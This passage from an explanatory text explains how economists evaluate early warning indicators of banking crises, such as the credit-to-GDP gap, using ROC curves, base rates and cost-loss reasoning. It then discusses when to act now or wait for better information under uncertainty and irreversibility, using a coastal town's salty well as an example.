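This way of counting favors the indicator. A single quarter above the alarm level in the three years before a crisis is enough for a hit, but the false alarm rate counts every quiet quarter separately. If each quarter were independent, an indicator that gave an alarm at random in one quarter out of five would catch 93% of crises by this count. The gap moves slowly, so its quarters aren't independent and it gains less from luck. Still, Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, got worse results when they counted each quarter before a crisis separately. The gap was above an alarm level of 6 in 66% of the quarters before crises and 29%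 of quiet ones.

The window can also make an indicator look worse than it is. The gap often passes its alarm level five to seven years before a crisis, and those early alarms count as false under a three-year window. In the Netherlands, the gap was above its alarm level from 1998 to 2004, before the crisis of 2008. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, explain that a long boom eventually raises the trend, which closes the gap even if the danger remains.

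### The ROC curve

Analysts show the trade-off between false alarms and misses by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible alarm level. The resulting line is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from wartime work on radar.

BIS's *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) works through the British record, which contains crises in 1991 and 2007. An alarm level of 9 for the gap catches both. Raising the level above 11.5 misses the 2007 crisis and cuts the hit rate to 50%, while lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms. With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the British curve has steps. Pooling many countries gives a smoother curve.

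A useless indicator produces a diagonal line, because its hit rate equals its false alarm rate at every alarm level. The better the indicator, the further its curve rises above the diagonal. The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises this in one number, from 0.5 for a useless indicator to 1 for a perfect one. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a crisis is higher than a randomly chosen reading from a quiet time.

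Aldasoro and colleagues calculated it at different times before a crisis. The debt service ratio in their table is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

| Quarters before the crisis | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt service ratio | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Property price gap | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

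To be useful to a supervisor, an indicator needs more than a good AUC. Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius proposed three further criteria: timing, stability and ease of interpretation. In their draft, *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), they call for at least a year's warning, partly because banks get a year to meet a higher capital requirement. They also want the warning to come no more than five years ahead, because booms are popular and people lose patience with a warning that seems to have been wrong.

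Stability means that an indicator should keep signalling as the crisis approaches. Property price growth fails this test because it tends to slow shortly before a crisis, and a supervisor can't tell at the time whether the slowdown is a healthy correction. The third criterion is that officials can understand the signal, since they tend to ignore signals they can't understand.

The credit gap does well on all three. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the finished version of their work, found that the gap was the best indicator at longer horizons and the debt service ratio was the best at shorter ones. For anyone who needs more than a year to respond, the gap's steady score of 0.77 to 0.80 is more useful than the debt service ratio's high score in the final quarter.

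Property prices are still useful in combination with debt. Aldasoro and colleagues tried requiring the property price gap to have been above 11 at some point in the previous three years, so that a late slowdown would not cancel the alarm. They lowered the alarm level for the debt service ratio from 1.8 to 0.4 points above its average to keep the hit rate at about two thirds. The false alarm rate fell from about 15% to 8%.

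### The dispute over revised estimates

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) objected in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* that nobody knows the true gap at the time. They reconstructed the gap American officials would have seen in each quarter and compared it with the gap calculated from all the data up to the end of 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

Early estimates of the gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend were revised mainly because later data can move the trend up or down. The trend is least certain at its most recent point, which is the one supervisors have to use. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures mattered less. Edge and Meisenzahl tried several ways of fitting a trend and counted a gap in the top tenth of its past values as an alarm. With every method, at most 40% of the alarms remained when they used the final gap.

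Edge and Meisenzahl were especially concerned about alarms in 2001–2003, just after a recession. If regulators had responded in mid-2003 by raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points, and banks had wanted another point as a margin, they would have been $67.3 billion short of capital. They cite an estimate that each dollar of shortfall reduces lending by $1.86, or about $125 billion in total.

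Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the gap should be judged by how well it predicts crises, not by how closely it matches a later estimate of itself. When they calculated the gap with hindsight, it predicted crises worse than the version available at the time, except in the last year before a crisis. For example, the hindsight version did not confirm the American alarms, but a severe crisis began in 2007.

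This is a good answer to the claim that revisions make the gap useless. But acting four to six years early still has a cost, and Edge and Meisenzahl were right to count it.

The economist James Hamilton argued more broadly in 2018 that nobody should use the Hodrick–Prescott filter for anything. He proposed predicting today's credit from its level several years earlier and treating the prediction error as the gap. Drehmann and Yetman compared the two methods on 41 economies and 27 crises. The best version of Hamilton's method had an AUC of 0.80, against 0.77 for the usual gap, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both gave the wrong signal about 30% of the time. Switching to Hamilton's method would correct the signal in roughly one quarter per decade.

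More recent work tries to improve the gap or test it in new places. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025), in *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps*, add credit forecasts and find that this helps predict the early stages of a credit boom. That could lengthen the lead time, but many booms end without a crisis, so it may not reduce false alarms. Oyungerel and Erdenebileg (2025), in *Technical Development of Countercyclical Capital Buffer Implementation in Mongolia’s Banking Sector*, found credit gaps among the strong predictors for Mongolia in 2000–2024. One country can have only a few crises in 25 years, so this is weak evidence about error rates.

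### What an alarm means when crises are rare

Most alarms from an indicator that catches 80% of crises can still be false, because quiet years are much more common than crises.

Suppose the chance of a crisis in any year is 4%, the hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 20%. In 1,000 years of records from many countries, 40 years precede a crisis and 960 don't. The indicator gives an alarm in 32 of the 40 and in 192 of the 960. Of the 224 alarms, only 32 come before a crisis:

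32 / (32 + 192) = 14%

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a crisis from 4% to 14%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 1%. But six in seven alarms are false. With the less favorable rates from Drehmann and Yetman, where the indicator catches 66% of crises and gives a false alarm 29% of the time when no crisis follows, only about 9% of alarms would be followed by a crisis.

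Aldasoro and colleagues give a much higher figure, putting the chance of a crisis after an alarm at around 50% in their sample, as a rule of thumb. Most of the difference comes from the longer window, because a crisis is more likely within three years than within one. If crises come every 20 to 25 years, as Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report, the starting probability for three years is about 12% to 15%. Given the gap's error rates, an alarm would raise that to 35% to 41%. The starting probability would have to be about 20% for an alarm to raise it to 50%. Anyone who quotes the chance of a crisis after an alarm should therefore also give the window and the starting probability.

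### When a weak alarm is worth acting on

A 14% chance of a crisis may be enough to act on. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid if the crisis were coming. Someone who acts pays C for certain and avoids L with probability p, so acting is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

This is the *cost-loss rule*. In the example, the probability of a crisis after an alarm is one in seven, so an alarm justifies any action that costs less than a seventh of the loss it would avoid. Drehmann and Yetman put the typical cost of a systemic banking crisis at 100% of GDP or more. After an alarm, an action that would prevent a tenth of that loss, or 10% of GDP, would be worth up to 1.4% of GDP.

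L is the loss that the action would avoid, which can be much smaller than the total loss from the crisis. If the action comes too late to prevent any damage, L is zero and the action isn't justified even when the crisis is certain. The rule also leaves out the value of waiting for better information.

This indicator can change the decision only when an action costs between a ninety-seventh and a seventh of the loss it would avoid. Without an alarm, the chance of a crisis is 8 in 776, or one in 97, so an action that costs less than a ninety-seventh of the loss is worth taking every year, like a permanent minimum for bank capital. An action that costs more than a seventh of the loss isn't worth taking even after an alarm.

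The same rule helps to choose the alarm level. Suppose the town's council, or a bank supervisor, can choose between three alarm levels for an indicator. The middle one has the error rates used above:

| Alarm level | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Extra hits per 1,000 years | Extra false alarms per 1,000 years | Chance that an extra alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 5% | 20 | 48 | 29% |
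| Middle | 80% | 20% | 12 | 144 | 8% |
| Low | 95% | 50% | 6 | 288 | 2% |

Lowering the alarm level is worthwhile only while the *extra* alarms meet the cost-loss rule, meaning that the share of them that are right exceeds the cost of acting as a share of the avoided loss. Going from the high level to the middle one catches 12 more crises but adds 144 false alarms, so only 8% of the extra alarms are right. If acting costs 10% of the avoided loss, the high level is therefore best, even though 14% of all alarms at the middle level are right. If acting costs 5%, the middle level is best, and if it costs 1%, the low level is best.

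On the ROC curve, this means choosing the point at which the slope equals

((1 − p) / p) × C / (L − C)

where p is now the chance of a crisis before anyone looks at the indicator. Drehmann and Juselius derive this condition in their 2012 draft. The slope is the number of percentage points of hit rate that one more point of false alarms buys. For p = 4% and a cost of 5% of the avoided loss, the required slope is 24 × 1/19, or about 1.3. Moving from the high to the middle level buys 2 points of hit rate for each point of false alarms, which is enough. Moving from middle to low buys only half a point, so the choice stops at the middle.

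Supervisors rarely know C and L well enough to do this with confidence. Drehmann and Juselius report a simulation in which plausible costs and benefits covered almost the whole range, including cases where only misses mattered or only false alarms did. Economists therefore use the AUC to compare indicators and the two-thirds rule to set alarm levels. In the table, the two-thirds rule would give the middle level regardless of the cost of acting. The rule is a convention, and Drehmann and Yetman acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary. A planner with even a rough idea of the cost of acting can do better by trying several values of C / L and checking whether the preferred alarm level changes.

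### Testing on events the analyst hasn't used

All these calculations need error rates that will hold in the future, but rates measured on the same crises an analyst used to choose the indicator will usually be too low. If the analyst tests enough candidates, some will fit the past by luck. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note that individual countries generally have two crises or fewer on record. In a country with two, a useless indicator that is in alarm half the time has a one in four chance of catching both, so about five out of twenty such indicators would have a perfect hit rate.

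This is *overfitting*, which means adjusting a method to accidents of past data that won't recur. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* attributes many failed predictions to overfitting. Researchers built models to explain a particular set of crises, such as those in Asia in 1997, and chose the indicators after they knew what had happened. The alarm level can overfit too. *Optimizing policymakers’ loss function in crisis prediction* (2017) found that a simpler way of setting it gave more stable alarm levels and better results on new data.

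The standard protection is to choose the indicator and its alarm level using one group of crises, then score them once on a second group that was held back. If the score is poor and the analyst adjusts the indicator in response, the second group no longer provides an independent test.

When many crises have the same cause, it is better to fit the alarm level on earlier crises and test it on later ones than to split them at random. In the smaller sample that Aldasoro and colleagues used to compare indicators, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the global financial crisis. An analyst who held back one country's 2008 crisis but fitted the alarm level to its neighbours' would be testing on nearly the same event. Aldasoro and colleagues made a partial check using separate periods for the household debt service ratio, which had passed its alarm level ahead of four of the six crises before 2000.

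Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* tested the signals approach on the crises of 1997 and 1998. The approach anticipated some of them fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, the main ones in Edison's work were a high false alarm rate and an inability to predict exactly when a crisis would come.

An indicator can also benefit from hindsight if its trend is estimated with later data, even if the analyst never looks at the list of crises. Drehmann and Yetman applied Hamilton's method to one country at a time, first using the full record and then only the data up to each quarter. The average AUC was 0.19 lower without the later data. For a version that used credit per person, the AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance, at some horizons. During a boom, such as the American one in the early 2000s,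 rapid credit growth became part of the estimated trend, so the gap stayed small. Even this test was easier than using the indicator in real time, because it used revised figures instead of those that officials had seen at the time.

### When people heed the warning

If supervisors act on an alarm and prevent the crisis, the alarm can look false in the record because no crisis followed it.

In the earlier example, 32 of the 224 alarms came before a crisis. Suppose supervisors now respond to every alarm and prevent half of those 32 crises. The record then contains 24 crises, of which the indicator signaled 16, so its hit rate appears to drop from 80% to 67%. The share of alarms that come before a crisis drops from 14% to 7%. If supervisors prevented all 32, only the eight crises without an alarm would remain, and the indicator would appear to have a hit rate of zero.

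Drehmann and Tsatsaronis expect the link between the credit gap and crises to weaken, because international bank rules now use the gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. They would count a weaker link as a sign of success. But the link would also weaken if the indicator had stopped working, so a weaker link alone doesn't show that the rules succeeded.

To tell the two apart, someone has to record what people did after each alarm. Analysts can then score the indicator on alarms that nobody acted on, or on the years before anyone used it. Both comparisons are imperfect, because supervisors are more likely to ignore alarms they already doubt, and older data come from a different financial system. It also helps to check whether the action worked as expected. If banks raised more capital and then absorbed losses that would previously have made them fail, the warning was probably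 useful.

### When the event has never happened

The town's council can estimate the false alarm rate even without a past disaster at its well, because that rate depends only on quiet years. If the alarm stayed silent through 20 independent quiet years, a false alarm rate above about 14% a year would be unlikely. But the council can't measure the hit rate without a past disaster, so it needs indirect evidence for that.

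Testing could start with *forecasts of intermediate steps*. Each year the engineer could forecast the next September's salt reading and give a range that should contain it nine times out of ten. If only five of the first ten readings fell inside their ranges, the model would almost certainly be wrong, since bad luck alone would produce a result that poor less than once in 500 tries. Good forecasts would show that the engineer understands how the salt is rising now, but not that it will keep rising the same way near 100 units, or that 100 is the right danger threshold.

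*Simulated histories* can supply events that the real record lacks. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis used them to test how much the credit gap depends on when the data begin. They generated 100 artificial credit histories, each 400 quarters long, and calculated the gap for each with and without the first 20 quarters. After ten years of data, the typical difference was under half a point, but in many histories it was several points. In the real data, the difference could take 20 years to disappear, but dropping the early quarters did not make the gap worse at predicting crises.

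Simulation is a good way to find faults in a method because it can produce a hundred histories, which no single country could supply. It can also give a hit rate for a harm nobody has seen, but that rate is correct only if the model behaves like the real system. An analyst who designs and tests the indicator with the same model may repeat a design mistake in the test.

Testing each link separately can provide evidence about the *causal mechanism*. The engineer could measure how fast salt moves through the ground, and researchers have tested links in ecological collapse by experimenting on whole lakes. The case for the credit gap's mechanism rests mostly on argument. Economists such as Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger described how long booms leave borrowers and lenders exposed, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis concede that no formal model underlies the indicator. Even if every link is real,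 the whole chain may be weaker or slower than tests of the separate links suggest.

The council could also study *comparable cases*, such as other wells along the coast that have already turned salty. This can help a great deal. When Drehmann and Yetman fitted Hamilton's method to all countries together instead of one at a time, the average AUC in their test without later data rose by 0.16. A country with no banking crises of its own can therefore learn from other countries' crises.

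The borrowed cases have to be similar enough to the case at hand, and nobody can prove in advance that they are. Most of the crises in the data come from advanced economies, and the credit gap is less accurate in emerging ones. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had at most ten emerging-economy crises to test it on. When an event has no close precedent, analysts can disagree about which cases are comparable, and each choice may give a different hit rate.

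A planner can still use the cost-loss rule when the inputs are uncertain. For example, if the false alarm rate is 20%, the hit rate is between 50% and 90%, and the yearly chance of the harm is between 1% and 10%, then the probability of harm after an alarm is between about 2.5% and 33%. An action is worth taking under all these assumptions if it costs less than about 2.5% of the loss it would avoid, and under none of them if it costs more than about 33%. Between those limits, the decision depends on which inputs the council believes, so it should publish them along with the alarm level.

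## Acting now or waiting for confirmation

The cost-loss rule compares acting now with never acting, but the council in the coastal town could also wait, learn more and decide later. Suppose it doesn't know whether the salt in its well will keep rising or stop by itself at a harmless level. Its experts put the chance of a dangerous rise at 30%. A dangerous rise would do 100 million worth of harm, and preventing it would cost 20 million.

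Acting now costs 20 million whatever happens to the salt. Never acting costs 0.3 × 100, or 30 million on average. If the council can wait without loss until it knows for certain which way the salt is going, it pays for prevention only in the dangerous case. Waiting then costs 0.3 × 20, or 6 million on average.

Delay usually allows some harm, though. If half the harm becomes unavoidable while the council waits, the dangerous case costs 20 million for prevention and 50 million for the remaining harm. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 70, or 21 million, which is slightly more than the cost of acting now. If delay makes a share s of the harm unavoidable, the expected cost of waiting is 6 + 30s million, so waiting is better than acting now as long as s is below 14/30, or about 47%.

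### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Being able to decide later has option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year brought this idea into environmental economics. In the simplest case, an owner chooses between preserving a piece of land and developing it. The owner can still develop preserved land later, but can't restore land once it is developed. If the owner will know more later about what each use is worth, preserving the land has an extra value that comparing the average value of each use leaves out.

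Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a formula:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the future benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over everything the owner might learn. The first term is the average benefit to an owner who learns before choosing the better use, and the second is the average benefit to one who must choose from the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an owner can always ignore new information.

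Based on average costs alone, the council would choose the 20 million option over the 30 million one. If it learns first and loses nothing by the delay, it pays 6 million on average. The difference of 14 million is the option value.

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If any one is missing, the council's 14 million disappears. If the council already knew that the salt was dangerous, it would pay 20 million whether it acted now or later. If it could get its money back whenever prevention proved unnecessary, acting now would cost only 6 million on average, the same as waiting. And if no study could settle the question, the council would have to make the same guess later.

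Information can be valuable even when waiting for it is a mistake. Suppose delay locks in half the harm. A council that waited and learned nothing would do best to leave the salt alone, at an average cost of 30 million, while one that learned the truth would pay 21 million. The information is therefore worth 9 million to a council that waits, but waiting is still 1 million worse than acting now. Fisher showed that the environmental version of option value and the business investment version were formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them more carefully. The environmental version measures the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve, while the business version measures the net value of preserving, which should determine whether to wait.

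### Harm and spending can both be irreversible

In the land example, only the damage is permanent, so option value favours caution. But spending on prevention can be irreversible too. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines how these two kinds of irreversibility conflict. People who expect to learn more may want to pollute less today in case the damage proves serious and lasting, but they may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary and can't be used for anything else.

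Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* why the outcome a planner should worry about depends on what is irreversible. If pollution stays in the air for centuries, the planner should worry most about bad news, which would come too late to undo the pollution, whereas rules can be relaxed after good news. If the main expense is equipment that lasts for decades, the planner should worry about good news, because it would mean the equipment was a waste.

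Both concerns fit into one comparison. Acting now is better than waiting for certain knowledge if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × U

Here p is the probability of danger, s is the share of the harm H that delay locks in, and U is the unrecoverable part of the prevention cost. The left side is the expected harm that waiting would lock in, and the right side is the money that acting now would waste. For the council with half the harm at stake, the left side is 15 million and the right side is 14 million.

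If the council leased equipment and could recover half its cost, U would fall to 10 million and the right side to 7 million. Waiting would then be better only if delay locked in less than 23% of the harm. According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should likewise commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of what the firm expects to learn.

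Whether the case for acting now or for waiting is stronger has been hard to settle for climate change. Pindyck describes a study in which Kolstad added learning to a standard climate-economy model and ran it over twenty ten-year periods. In the model, only the irreversibility of spending on emissions cuts mattered, because warming was slow enough for people to cut emissions a little more later. Pindyck's own models also favoured waiting.

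None of those models included a catastrophe. Harry Clarke and William Reed built one that does, and its result depends on whether pollution changes the risk. If a catastrophe is equally likely whatever people emit, the best policy in the model is to pollute more now, because cutting emissions would not reduce the risk. If the risk rises steeply with pollution, the best policy is to pollute less. Pindyck concluded in 2006 that research had not shown whether to move fast or slowly, and that the models with catastrophes had mostly assumed them without evidence of how likely they were. His review is old, but readers of such studies can still learn from it that a model without a danger threshold will tend to favor waiting.

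### When the new information is imperfect

Few studies are conclusive. Suppose the council's study is 80% accurate, reporting danger in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. It will then report danger with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. After such a report, the probability of danger is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. After a reassuring report, it is 0.06 / 0.62, or just under 10%.

If nothing is lost by delay, the council should act after a report of danger and otherwise do nothing. It then pays 20 million in 38% of cases and loses the full 100 million in the 6% of cases where the danger is real but the study misses it. The average cost is 7.6 + 6, or 13.6 million, which is more than twice the cost of waiting for certain knowledge but less than the cost of acting now.

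| Accuracy of the study | Cost of waiting if delay locks in nothing (millions) | Cost if it locks in half the harm (millions) | Waiting wins if delay locks in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 21.0 | 47% |
| 90% | 9.8 | 23.3 | 38% |
| 80% | 13.6 | 25.6 | 27% |
| 70% | 17.4 | 27.9 | 12% |
| 60% | 20.0 | 30.0 | Never |

The council has no reason to wait for a study that is only 60% accurate, because it would act whatever the study found. Even after a reassuring report, the probability of danger would be 22%, and prevention is worth its cost whenever that probability is above 20%. The study becomes useful only if its accuracy is above about 63%.

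Waiting for "confirmation" can also mean setting the standard too high. Scientists often want 95% confidence before they announce a finding. If the council wanted to be 95% sure of danger, it would need three independent studies in a row, each 80% accurate, to report danger. Two would bring the probability only to 87%. Yet prevention is worth paying for at a 20% probability of danger if no harm is locked in, and at 40% if half is, because there is then less left to save. The scientists' standard is meant to keep false findings out of the literature and isn't based on the cost of a pipeline.

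### When the news never stops

So far, the council has waited for a single study, after which it makes a final decision. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models uncertainty that never ends. The yearly damage from each ton of a pollutant rises and falls at random, and society can pay a sunk cost at any time to stop the emissions permanently. The problem is to find how high the damage per ton must be before society should pay.

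In his example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year and stopping them costs $2 billion. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, stopping is worthwhile if that damage exceeds $16. At $20, stopping produces $2.5 billion in benefits, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to stop later is worth $0.78 billion, so society does better to wait. By waiting, it can avoid spending the money if the damage falls and still stop the emissions if the damage rises.

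The trigger for action is the ordinary threshold multiplied by a margin:

margin = γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

This version applies to damage that is as likely to drift down as up. The discount rate is r, and the volatility σ is roughly the size of a typical yearly change as a proportion of the current level.

| Volatility | Margin | Damage per ton at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $16 |
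| 0.2 | 2 | $32 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | $60 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | $101 |

These margins are large partly because the assumptions favour waiting. Damage grows in proportion to the amount of pollutant, so there is no danger threshold. The policy is all or nothing. The cost of stopping stays at $2 billion, so postponing it makes it cheaper in present-value terms.

Luo and Shevchenko (2013), in *When to Bite the Bullet?*, show that the best time to act depends heavily on whether the price of acting is fixed. They used a 1997 climate model in which society pays once to slow warming. With a fixed price, the best time to act was on average 122 years away, or 53 years without random variation. When the price grew at the discount rate, the best time was immediately. They also doubt that averages are a sensible guide when there is only one climate. Under the plan with the lowest average cost, total costs averaged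 $62 billion but had a 10% chance of exceeding $121 billion.

The planner in these models knows the average direction of the trend, but the council does not. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a planner who doesn't know whether the cost of pollution grows or shrinks on average. The planner watches the cost, updates the probability that it is growing, and acts when that probability passes a required level. That level rises over time, so a planner who has watched for longer should require stronger evidence.

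Greater volatility again delays action. But widening the gap between the two possible trends, so that the cost either grows faster or shrinks faster, leads to earlier action on average. Whether uncertainty justifies delay therefore depends on what is uncertain. Noisy readings are a reason to wait, but doubt about whether the trend is mild or severe can be a reason to act sooner.

### When expecting to learn justifies less caution

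Larry Epstein found in 1980 that people who expect better information should be more careful in the meantime only if the future cost of doing a little more of the risky activity today rises at an increasing rate with the probability of harm. Bad news then increases that cost by more than equally strong good news reduces it.

Suppose the probability of harm is now 30%, and a study will move it to 0% or 60% with equal chance. If one more unit of activity today has a future cost of 0 when the probability is 0%, 10 when it is 30%, and 30 when it is 60%, the average cost is 15 with the study and 10 without it. Expecting the study is then a reason to hold back. If the cost at 60% is 16 instead of 30, the average with the study is 8, and expecting the study is a reason to do more.

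Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what this means for a product whose harm builds up with use, such as asbestos or fossil fuel. Better information has two effects. It lets people adapt later, which makes them better off on average and less worried about the future, so they use more now. It also makes their future depend on what the news turns out to be, and cautious people respond to that risk by using less now. For fairly simple risks, the second effect wins only if

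−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

where v is the satisfaction people get from a given level of consumption and each prime marks a derivative. The left side measures *prudence*, the tendency to save when the future becomes riskier, and the right side is twice their aversion to risk. In the most common formula for v, with relative risk aversion g, the two sides are (g + 1)/x and 2g/x at consumption x, so the condition holds only if g is 1 or less.

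Published estimates of g range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues with g at 0.5, expecting good information reduced present use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reverse the build-up. With g at 2 and a reversible build-up, the same expectation increased present use. When the build-up was irreversible, present use could rise or fall.

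*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the link between learning and caution holds more widely than economists had thought, but agrees that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The council's example includes none of this. It counts only money and treats losing a million as exactly as bad as gaining a million is good. That simplification doesn't work for a loss large enough to change how people live.

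### Thresholds that people cross without knowing it

The council knows that its water becomes undrinkable at 100 units. In many systems nobody knows the danger threshold, and nobody notices when it is crossed, because the harm follows years later. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) compares this to skating on thinning ice. After the first crack, a skater can still turn back, and will come to less harm if the ice breaks close to the shore. In the paper's model, though, nobody notices the first crack, which represents crossing the threshold.

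Planners in this position need to know how likely it is that a catastrophe is already on its way. Liski and Salanié call this probability the *legacy of the past*. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a recent rise in pressure crossed the threshold, that the harm would follow after ten years on average, and that pressure has been steady since. After t years without a catastrophe,

legacy = 0.3e^(−t/10) / (0.7 + 0.3e^(−t/10))

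This falls to 14% after ten quiet years and to about 5% after twenty. If the average delay were fifty years, the legacy would still be 22% after twenty years. A quiet decade is therefore reassuring for a fast system but provides little evidence about a slow one, such as an ice sheet.

Earlier models had avoided the question by assuming an answer. Some treated the catastrophe as certain to come, so that people could only prepare for it. Others assumed that if nothing had happened yet, the threshold must still lie ahead. Liski and Salanié combine the two. Leaving out an adjustment for the delay, the expected cost of one more unit of pressure is

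(1 − legacy) × h × D + legacy × D′

where h is the chance that the extra unit crosses a threshold not yet crossed, D is the damage from the catastrophe, and D′ is the additional damage if it strikes when pressure is one unit higher.

Let h be 1% and D be 100, so that the extra unit costs 1 with no legacy. If the size of the catastrophe hardly depends on the pressure at the time, D′ might be 0.2. A legacy of 50% would then reduce the cost of the extra unit to 0.6, and people should push further. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because people may as well enjoy the benefits first if disaster is probably coming and nobody can soften it. But if D′ is 4, the same legacy raises the cost to 2.5, and people should pull back.

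In that second case, the best policy can reverse over time. Liski and Salanié simulate an epidemic that may cause a health system to collapse. A planner who cares mainly about saving lives starts with a complete lockdown, relaxes it as months pass without a collapse, and eventually lets infections return to their original level. A larger legacy lengthens the lockdown but doesn't change the final level of infections.

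The fatalistic result is doubtful in practice. It holds only if people can do little to reduce the damage between the crossing and the catastrophe, but they can often move away from a coast or store food. The model also treats every crossing as final, although managers in the lake fishery model could still reverse a collapse by stopping angling soon enough. Its planner cannot detect a crossing and learns only from how long it has gone without a catastrophe. An indicator that revealed whether a crossing had happened would move the legacy towards 0 or 1, so people would know whether to prepare for the damage or concentrate on avoiding it.

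### Between acting and waiting

When delay makes half the harm unavoidable, the council's two obvious choices cost 20 and 21 million, but it may have cheaper ones. The costs and effects in this table are invented, but real planners use plans of each kind. Every plan ends with full prevention if a perfect study finds danger.

| Plan | Harm locked in by delay | Average cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
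| Wait | 50% | 21 |
| Act now | None | 20 |
| Spend 5 on pumping less while waiting | 25% | 5 + 6 + 7.5 = 18.5 |
| Spend 3 on a study that takes a third of the time | 17% | 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 |
| Spend 2 on designs and permits, to build sooner | 10% | 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 |

Each plan works by reducing the harm that delay locks in, and each percentage point of reduction is worth 0.3 million. Preparing the designs and permits in advance looks best here because it costs little and most of the delay came from paperwork. It also helps when information is imperfect. With the 80% accurate study, it lowers the cost of waiting from 25.6 million to 18 million.

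Partial measures are most attractive when people can strengthen or cancel them. In Pindyck's 1998 paper, a society that can cut emissions only once waits longer under greater uncertainty and then cuts more, while one that can cut in steps makes part of the cut immediately. In one example without uncertainty, the best first step reduced emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000. Greater uncertainty made the first step smaller, because Pindyck assumed that no step could be undone. A pumping limit that the council could lift next year would need less evidence than an irreversible step.

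Preparation also has risks. Once the design is finished, contractors and officials have a reason to want the pipeline built, which is a small example of the entrenchment that worried Collingridge. People can also keep preparing instead of deciding, unless they have agreed beforehand which indicator reading will trigger the next stage.

Faster learning is usually worth paying for, but learning by adding to the problem is dangerous. Pindyck mentions a model by David Kelly and Charles Kolstad in which the chance to learn can justify higher emissions now, since a higher concentration reveals more about how the climate responds. The logic is correct, but it means experimenting on the thing one wants to protect. By contrast, the council can use a borehole near the shore to measure the salt without adding any.

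### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws deal with uncertain harm through the *precautionary principle*. Gollier and colleagues quote the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration: where a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

This wording requires less than people often suppose. It would rule out a councillor's argument that the council should do nothing because a 30% chance of danger isn't proof. It would still allow the council to wait for a perfect study when delay locks in only a quarter of the harm, because waiting then costs 13.5 million and acting now costs 20 million. The council still has to work out what is cost-effective.

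Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, name three economic effects that may support the principle. The first two are the irreversibility effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described and the response of prudent people to a riskier future. The third is *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Suppose the council's experts had given a range of 10% to 50% instead of 30%. With half the harm at stake, waiting for a perfect study would cost 7 million at 10% and 35 million at 50%, while acting now would cost 20 million whatever the probability. A council that dislikes ambiguity would give more weight to the 35 million.

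In a separate chapter, Gollier and Treich judge that the economic basis for precaution is weak, because other effects can work against it. They also warn that interest groups can use the precautionary principle for protectionism or demagogy. For example, a country that wants to keep out foreign beef can always cite a risk that nobody has ruled out.

Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe, as some people now propose for advanced AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on a pesticide may bring back malaria, and slow drug approval leaves patients untreated. He argued that people miss the contradiction because they look at only one of the risks.

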